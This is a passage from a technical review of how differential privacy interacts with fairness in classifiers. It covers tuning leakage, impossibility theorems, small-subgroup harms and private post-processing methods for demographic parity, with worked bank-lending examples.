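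The true privacy loss from tuning is much lower than the sum of the losses from every run. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, tuning leaks only a modest amount of private information if every candidate run is private. It also shows that choosing hyperparameters from non-private runs can leak private information. This practice is common, and its leakage is harder to account for. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives an example in which the true privacy loss almost equals the best known bound, so better proofs alone cannot lower the general bound much. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments in which tuning leaked hardly anything in practical settings, where the attacker cannot control steps such as validation.

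Tuning can also weaken privacy protection without changing ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that the usual ways to raise accuracy at a fixed ε, such as larger batches and more training steps, make privacy worse as measured in practice. A bank that tunes its private model until the fairness gap closes may therefore have reduced its customers' privacy.

### Pretrained models

Many organisations now take a network trained on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their private records. The network already recognises useful features, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients.

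In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on chest X-rays at ε = 8. On one dataset, AUC was 89.2% with privacy and 90.0% without. On a second, they divided patients by age, sex and race and measured how far each subgroup's AUC was from the AUC for all patients. Averaged over 20 runs, these disparities were no worse overall with privacy than without, although individual small subgroups varied more. They concluded that the large disparities in earlier work are not inherent to private training, especially when the private model is nearly as accurate as a good non-private one. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) still finds cases where privacy noise and imbalanced data together harm minorities most.

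The benefit of pretraining depends on the data used for it. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. With ε at most 1, privacy lowered average AUC by 5.1 points for networks pretrained on other chest X-rays, and by 17.8 points for networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. With private training, pretraining on chest X-rays also gave the best results for the worst-performing demographic subgroup. This fits the theory in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, in which fine-tuning works less well as the features of the public and private data diverge.

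Training details also affect how much AUC a model loses. Berrada and colleagues also pretrained on everyday photographs, but lost 3.6 points of AUC at ε = 1 on CheXpert, one of the X-ray datasets in both papers. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues lost 14.6 points on CheXpert after that kind of pretraining. The two groups used different networks, pretraining images and training settings.

Neither result shows how privacy affects demographic parity, because a subgroup's AUC does not determine how many of its members receive a positive prediction. If privacy lowered every score in group B by the same amount, the ranking within the group and its AUC would stay the same, but fewer of its members would score above the cut-off.

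*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that used DP-SGD throughout pretraining with ε = 2, with two non-private models from Google's Gemma family. VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotyped sentences over alternatives, but it was not reliably less biased when writing text, answering questions or classifying people in datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. The classification results also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Privacy was not the only difference between the models, since one non-private model was from a newer generation and the other was twice as large as VaultGemma.

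### Testing the bound fairly

These experiments used neural networks and clipping, which the bound of Mangold and colleagues does not cover, so the results neither confirm nor contradict it.

Most of the datasets are also small for the size of the networks, so √p/(nε), the order of the distance in the theory, is very large. The smile-detection network of Farrand and colleagues has about 11 million parameters and 30,000 training images. At ε = 4.98, this ratio is over 600 times larger than for the logistic regression on CelebA described earlier. Even if the theory applied, we could not expect it to give a useful bound, and a large change in fairness would not be surprising.

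The experiments are more consistent with the causes of harm discussed in the previous section. The results on digits fit the claim that clipping and noise weaken what a network learns from rare examples, and the results on reptiles fit the claim that rarity is not the only factor. However, those explanations mostly concern loss rather than approval rates.

Comparing a tuned private model with a tuned non-private one answers a practical question: what happens if a bank does its best with each method? It does not isolate the effect of privacy, because the two models may also differ in learning rate, batch size and length of training. A fair test of the bound would change only the noise:

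1. Choose one strongly convex loss, such as regularised logistic regression, and keep the regulariser fixed.
2. Train the non-private reference model to its minimum.
3. Add the noise that the theorem specifies, without any clipping that changes the gradients.
4. Draw the noise many times, and record how often the signed fairness gap changes by more than the bound allows.
5. Repeat with different values of n and ε, keeping the mix of groups, the decision cut-off and the test set the same.

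The logistic regression experiments of Mangold and colleagues come close to this design. Researchers could test how far their result extends by first adding clipping to the same convex model and then replacing the model with a neural network. They would also need to train the network without privacy several times to account for the effect of the random seed on fairness.

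## How fair a private classifier can be

Mangold and colleagues prove a bound on how much privacy can change a model's fairness, but a regulator will usually ask how fair the model itself is. Under strong assumptions, several theorems show that a private classifier cannot be both accurate and fair, but other researchers have designed private classifiers with a provably small demographic parity gap.

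### Guaranteed fairness with delta = 0

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued that privacy sometimes prevents a classifier from having exactly the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, even if the learner knows the whole population instead of a sample. They also showed that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability.

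In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proves a broader impossibility result from three premises. The result covers demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds.

- The learner satisfies differential privacy with delta = 0 and some finite epsilon.
- Every classifier that the learner could output is at least approximately fair, however unlikely that output is.
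- The learner keeps this promise for every possible population.

Such a learner can output only constant classifiers, which approve everyone or refuse everyone. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any classifier that the learner outputs with positive probability for one population. Since delta is zero, a small change to the population can shrink that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it cannot become zero.
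2. A chain of small changes connects any two populations. The learner could therefore output the same classifier for every population.
3. If the classifier is not constant, there is someone in one group whom it refuses and someone in the other whom it approves. In a population made up only of copies of these two people, the demographic parity gap is 100 points.

Adding a few people with the opposite outcomes to each group extends the argument to equality of opportunity and equalized odds.

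Agarwal also found an error in the earlier proof by Cummings and colleagues. They had calculated two true positive rates as ¼ − τ and ¼ + τ, but both are 1, so the classifier they took to be unfair satisfies equality of opportunity. Agarwal still believes their claim is correct.

The theorem is so strong because it allows no exceptions. If a bank has 10,000 records and uses epsilon = 0.5, replacing all the records one by one could shrink the probability of an unfair classifier by a factor of e^5000. Under the theorem, even this remaining probability counts as a failure, though it is too small to matter to a bank. Agarwal suggests relaxing the result by requiring fairness only with high probability or by considering only reasonably well-behaved populations.

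### Group privacy

The chain of small changes in Agarwal's proof also shows how differential privacy protects several people at once, which is called group privacy. If δ = 0, changing k records can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). For 10 people and ε = 0.1, that factor is e, or about 2.72. If δ is positive, the additive term also grows, here from δ to about 16δ.

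Group privacy limits what a model can learn about a small group. Suppose ten customers have an unusual job, nobody else's record helps to predict whether such people repay, and the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. With ε = 0.1, changing all ten outcomes from "repaid" to "defaulted" can change the probability of approval by a factor of at most e. Even the best private learner will therefore make the wrong decision about this job at least 27% of the time. For k people, the error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^(kε)).

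| People in the group | Minimum error, epsilon = 0.1 | Minimum error, epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| 30 | 4.7% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.005% | practically 0 |

This argument explains harm to very small groups, but not to a minority with thousands of records. The limit also does not apply if the learner can predict a small group's outcomes from other people's records.

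### Many small subgroups

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, study a population with a few large subgroups and many tiny ones. Each subgroup has a single correct label, independent of the other subgroups' labels. The number of tiny subgroups grows in proportion to the number of training records, so collecting more data never gives the learner many examples of each.

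A private learner provably often misclassifies any subgroup with fewer than about 0.69/ε training records, provided δ is small. At ε = 0.1, this covers subgroups with up to six records. If there are two equally likely labels, the learner misclassifies such subgroups at least one sixth of the time.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, for some populations, a private learner has an overall error below 2.5% but is at least 50 percentage points less accurate on the tiny subgroups than overall. The result applies to learners with epsilon below 1.11 and delta below 0.01 that correctly classify every subgroup they have seen more than once.

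However, privacy is not the main cause of that gap. The proof assumes ten tiny subgroups for every training record, so at least 97% of them never appear in the training data. It also assumes that no label has a probability above 10%. A learner without privacy would therefore misclassify at least 90% of the unseen subgroups and would also have a gap of more than 50 points. The paper does not make this comparison. The proof also treats the error on tiny subgroups as at most 10%, although its assumption about labels makes the error at least 90% for the unseen ones. The theorem still holds if the tiny subgroups make up no more than 2.5% of the population, instead of the 26% the proof allows.

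Theorem 2 is more general and allows an average of up to one training record per tiny subgroup. At an average of one, 63% of the tiny subgroups appear in the data. With two equally likely labels, a non-private learner that gets every observed subgroup right has an error of 18% on the tiny subgroups. The group privacy limit above implies that a private learner's error is at least 31% at epsilon = 1 and 47% at epsilon = 0.1.

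Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extremely strong privacy can make the groups more equal by causing errors on the large subgroups too. But with 100,000 records, two equally likely labels, large subgroups of 10% each and tiny subgroups totaling 20%, the theorem requires an epsilon of about 0.00008 and lowers the maximum possible gap only from 80 points to 67.

Their experiments suggest that subgroup size does not fully explain the harm. When they used 11 attributes to divide the CelebA photographs into subgroups, private training especially harmed the small ones. When they used 11 other attributes, the subgroups were similar in size to the first set, but the small ones were not harmed in the same way. One possible reason is that the network could classify these subgroups using what it had learned from other photographs. The theory rules this out because it assumes the labels are independent.

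They caution that their theorems apply only under certain assumptions about the data, and that some real datasets may allow a better trade-off. Say and colleagues are more critical, writing that such impossibility results often rest on assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

### Why these results do not contradict the bound

Agarwal's theorem is about how fair a private model is, while Mangold and colleagues bound how much privacy changes a model's fairness. Their bound also allows a small probability of failure, which Agarwal's premises do not.

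None of these papers fully explains how the bound fits with the results on tiny subgroups, where privacy can do real harm, so the following argument is an inference.

In the earlier example of the bank with 100,000 customers, μ = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.5, strong convexity limits each customer's influence even without privacy. Replacing one record moves the reference model by at most 0.002, and replacing ten moves it by at most 0.02. If ten unusual customers share all their features with everyone else, the other 99,990 largely determine their predictions whether or not the bank adds noise, so the ten have little accuracy to lose from privacy.

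The situation changes if the model has a parameter that applies only to those ten people. Suppose that all ten repaid and that their scores depend only on this parameter. Ordinary logistic regression will approve them, but the regulariser keeps the parameter at about 0.005. The privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.021, so the private model refuses them in 41% of draws. More customers would not help, because with a million customers the parameter and the noise would both be ten times smaller, and the noise would still flip the decision 41% of the time.

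This is compatible with the bound because the pointwise Lipschitz constant for these ten people grows in proportion to n, so the bound still holds but no longer shrinks. The bound shrinks at a rate of 1/n only if the constant and the number of parameters stay roughly the same as the dataset grows. That assumption is reasonable for groups that keep their share of the population, but not if every new batch of data brings new tiny groups, each with its own parameter.

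### Equalising approval rates after training

Say and colleagues object that Mangold and colleagues provide no explicit fairness guarantee, because their reference model may be unfair. This is true, as Mangold and colleagues had already acknowledged. To guarantee a small gap, a bank has to change the classifier.

One way to make a private classifier fairer is post-processing, which means training it as usual and then adjusting its decisions. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) introduced an early private method of this kind for equalized odds and identified trade-offs that arise only when a learner must be private, fair and accurate at once.

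In *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024) use post-processing to achieve demographic parity. If a bank's private classifier approves 64% of group A and 38% of group B, demographic parity would require making the two approval rates equal.

1. Measure each group's approval rate on the bank's records and add noise to both rates.
2. Take the midpoint of the two noisy rates, here about 51%, as the target.
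3. Refuse a random 20% of the people in group A whom the classifier would approve, and approve a random 21% of those in group B whom it would refuse.

The procedure changes 13% of the decisions in each group. These percentages add up to 26, the size of the original gap, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that no method can reach parity with a smaller sum. They use this sum because a count over the whole population could hide large changes in a small group.

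A drawback of choosing at random is that an applicant in group A with a 95% chance of repaying is as likely to lose a loan as one with a 55% chance.

If the groups have n_A and n_B records and the bank spends ε_A and ε_B on measuring their approval rates, the expected gap is at most

1/(n_A · ε_A) + 1/(n_B · ε_B) + 1/(2√n_A) + 1/(2√n_B).

The terms with epsilon come from the privacy noise, and the other two come from sampling error. With 50,000 records in each group and an epsilon of 0.1 for each rate, the limit is 0.49 percentage points. If group B has 1,000 of the 100,000 records, the limit rises to 2.7 points.

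Ghoukasian and Asoodeh cite the earlier impossibility results as a reason to allow a positive delta. But the noise they add to the approval rates does not require a positive delta, so their method could start from a classifier with delta = 0 and keep delta at zero. This would not contradict Agarwal's theorem, because the method guarantees a small gap only on average or with high probability.

### Moving the cut-offs

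A bank can limit the changes to borderline applicants by using a different cut-off for each group instead of reversing decisions at random. DP2DP, a method by Say and colleagues, does this and works with two or more labels.

1. Train a private model on labelled records to estimate the probability of each label for each person.
2. Take a separate set of N records without labels, calculate each group's share of them, and add noise to the shares.
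3. Use these records to choose an adjustment for each label that brings the groups' prediction rates within a target gap ρ. The method finds the adjustments by gradient descent, with noise added at every step.
4. Predict the label with the highest adjusted score.

The second set needs no labels because demographic parity does not depend on them, so a bank could use applicants it refused, whose repayment it never observed. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds would require labels.

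Using separate datasets for the two stages also saves privacy budget. If each stage satisfies differential privacy with epsilon = 0.5, the whole procedure does too, because each person's record appears in only one stage. If both stages used the same records, the total epsilon could be 1.

With two labels, the adjustments amount to a single number τ. The bank approves an applicant if the estimated probability of repayment is at least

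½ + τ/(2π_A) for group A, or ½ − τ/(2π_B) for group B,

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population. With equal groups and τ = 0.08, the cut-offs are 58% and 42%. If group A has 90% of the population and τ = 0.02, they are about 51% and 40%, so the small group's cut-off moves nine times as far. This helps overall accuracy because changing decisions in a small group affects fewer people, but the small group bears more of the adjustment.

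Say and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most ρ plus a term proportional to log(N)/√N. The original objective has kinks where the predicted label changes, which would make it hard to optimize with ordinary gradient descent. They therefore replace it with a smooth approximation, which they make more accurate as N grows. Their bound includes error from sampling, from the approximation, and from stopping the noisy search after finitely many steps. The best non-private guarantee they know of has the same rate except for the logarithm.

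Like the method of Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, DP2DP needs to know each applicant's group when the bank makes its decision.

### Choosing the cut-offs privately

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, use the same formula for the cut-offs but find τ differently. They present two methods: CDP-Fair, for one organisation that holds all the data, and FDP-Fair, for several organisations, such as hospitals, that share only private summaries.

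CDP-Fair uses half of the records to estimate repayment probabilities, with added noise. On the other half, it calculates group A's approval rate minus group B's for every possible τ. Raising τ makes approval harder in group A and easier in group B, so this gap never increases as τ rises. CDP-Fair then adds the same random amount to every gap and chooses the τ closest to zero that brings the noisy gap within a target α. Xue and Yu prove that the true gap exceeds α by an amount of order 1/√N + 1/(Nε), up to logarithmic factors.

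The argument that this choice of τ is private appears flawed. The curve is a step function, and each step occurs at a value of τ determined by one customer's features. Shifting the curve up or down hides its height but leaves each step at the same τ. So unless τ stays at zero, the published τ equals one particular customer's value and, barring ties, could not have been chosen without that customer's record. At epsilon = 0.5 and delta = one in a million, the chance that τ reveals a given customer in this way can be almost 2%, far more than delta allows.

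FDP-Fair avoids this problem even when there is only one organisation. It divides the possible values of τ into fixed intervals, counts the people in each, and publishes the counts with noise. Finding how many people lie above a given τ could then mean adding up hundreds of noisy counts, so FDP-Fair arranges the intervals in a binary tree, in which each node counts everyone in the two intervals below it. With 1,024 intervals, the number of people above any τ is the sum of at most ten noisy counts.

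This method's fairness guarantee is weaker than CDP-Fair's because the excess over α also depends on how well the method estimates repayment probabilities. When several organisations hold the data, each adds noise to its own counts, so the combined result is less accurate than if one organisation held all the data.

### What privacy and fairness cost in accuracy

Xue and Yu also bound FDP-Fair's excess risk, which here means its extra errors compared with the most accurate classifier that meets the parity target, corrected for any difference between the two classifiers' gaps. The table shows the four parts of the bound. N is the number of records at a single organisation, d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the chance of repayment varies with those features, and a larger γ means fewer people are near the cut-offs. The rates omit constants and logarithms.

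| Source of the extra errors | General rate | Two features, β = γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating repayment probabilities | N^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) | 1/√N |
| Privacy noise in those estimates | (Nε)^(−β(1+γ)/(β+d)) | 1/(Nε)^(2/3) |
| Finding the right cut-offs | N^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 1/N |
| Privacy noise in finding them | (Nε)^(−(1+γ)/γ) | 1/(Nε)² |

Finding the cut-offs adds comparatively little here because it requires estimating only one number, τ, while the method must also estimate a repayment probability for every combination of features. Those probabilities get harder to estimate as the number of features grows. With ten features instead of two, the first rate slows from 1/√N to 1/N^(1/6). The last two parts disappear if the most accurate classifier already meets the parity target.

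This split does not count the accuracy a bank loses by requiring parity at all, because the baseline classifier already satisfies that requirement. In the simulated data, the best unconstrained classifier misclassifies 10.6% of people and has a gap of 55.9 points. Any classifier with a much smaller gap must make more errors, however much data the bank has and however weak its privacy protection.

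### Results on real data

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compared their method with DP-FERMI, which penalises differences between groups during private training. For each setting, the table shows the version of DP-FERMI with roughly the same accuracy as their method. All values are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and total epsilon | Random adjustment: accuracy | Gap, in points | DP-FERMI: accuracy | Gap, in points |
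|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 3 | 77.6% | 0.74 | 77.7% | 1.82 |
| Adult, 9 | 77.9% | 0.91 | 77.8% | 1.21 |
| Credit Card, 3 | 78.4% | 0.86 | 78.5% | 1.93 |
| Credit Card, 9 | 79.0% | 0.56 | 79.0% | 1.05 |

All the gaps are below 2 points, so approximate parity is possible with private training. But the accuracy on Adult is unimpressive. About 76% of people in that dataset earn no more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicted this for everyone would be almost as accurate and have no gap. With a stronger penalty, DP-FERMI reached a gap of 0.30 points on Adult at epsilon = 9, but its accuracy fell to 76.9%.

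On Adult, the random adjustment did not produce a smaller gap when the total epsilon rose from 3 to 9. This makes sense because, in both cases, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh used an epsilon of only 0.05 for each group's approval rate and the rest to train the classifier.

Say and colleagues tested DP2DP on Adult at epsilon = 0.5 and 1. It made fewer errors than earlier private methods whose fairness gaps were similar or larger, and it came close to its non-private version. But these results do not test the log(N)/√N guarantee. With their settings, the theorem requires a constant step size of at most 0.00002, but the experiments used step sizes of at least 0.1. The experiments also ran for only 100 steps, while the stated rate assumes N² steps, or about 95 million for the unlabelled part of Adult.

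Xue and Yu repeated their experiments on Adult 200 times. On average, both of their methods kept the gap below the chosen target, while classifiers without a fairness step far exceeded the stricter targets. Privacy increased the error rate, but less at larger values of epsilon. They found similar results on a dataset of law school applicants. In a simulation with 7,200 records, FDP-Fair's error rate rose as they split the records among more organisations.

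### Why the gap shrinks more slowly than the privacy-induced change

The bound on the privacy-induced change shrinks in proportion to √p/n, while the guarantees for DP2DP and CDP-Fair shrink roughly as 1/√N. The slower rate comes from sampling. These methods aim for parity in the whole population but can measure approval rates only on a sample, which would leave an error of order 1/√N even without privacy noise. A private model and its reference model can be trained on the same data, so the distance between them contains no sampling error. Lemma 3.4 of Mangold and colleagues, which compares a sample with the population, contains the same slower term.

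The limit that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh derive separates the two sources of error. The example below uses two equal groups and an epsilon of 0.1 for each approval rate.

| Total records | From privacy noise | From sampling | Limit on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 points | 1.41 points | 1.81 points |
| 100,000 | 0.04 points | 0.45 points | 0.49 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 points | 0.14 points | 0.15 points |

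Sampling accounts for most of the limit at all three sizes, and its share grows with the number of records.

A slower rate can still give a much better guarantee at a realistic sample size. For a bank with 100,000 customers, the bound in the earlier example limited the change caused by privacy to 87 points, whereas post-processing limits the expected gap to about half a point. The post-processing limit is tighter because the bank measures the approval rates after adding noise to the model, so it only has to allow for a little extra noise in two approval rates rather than the worst possible effect of noise in 20 parameters.

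But a classifier with a small gap can still make poor decisions, because DP2DP's fairness guarantee holds for any probabilities estimated in the first stage, even if privacy noise has made them useless.
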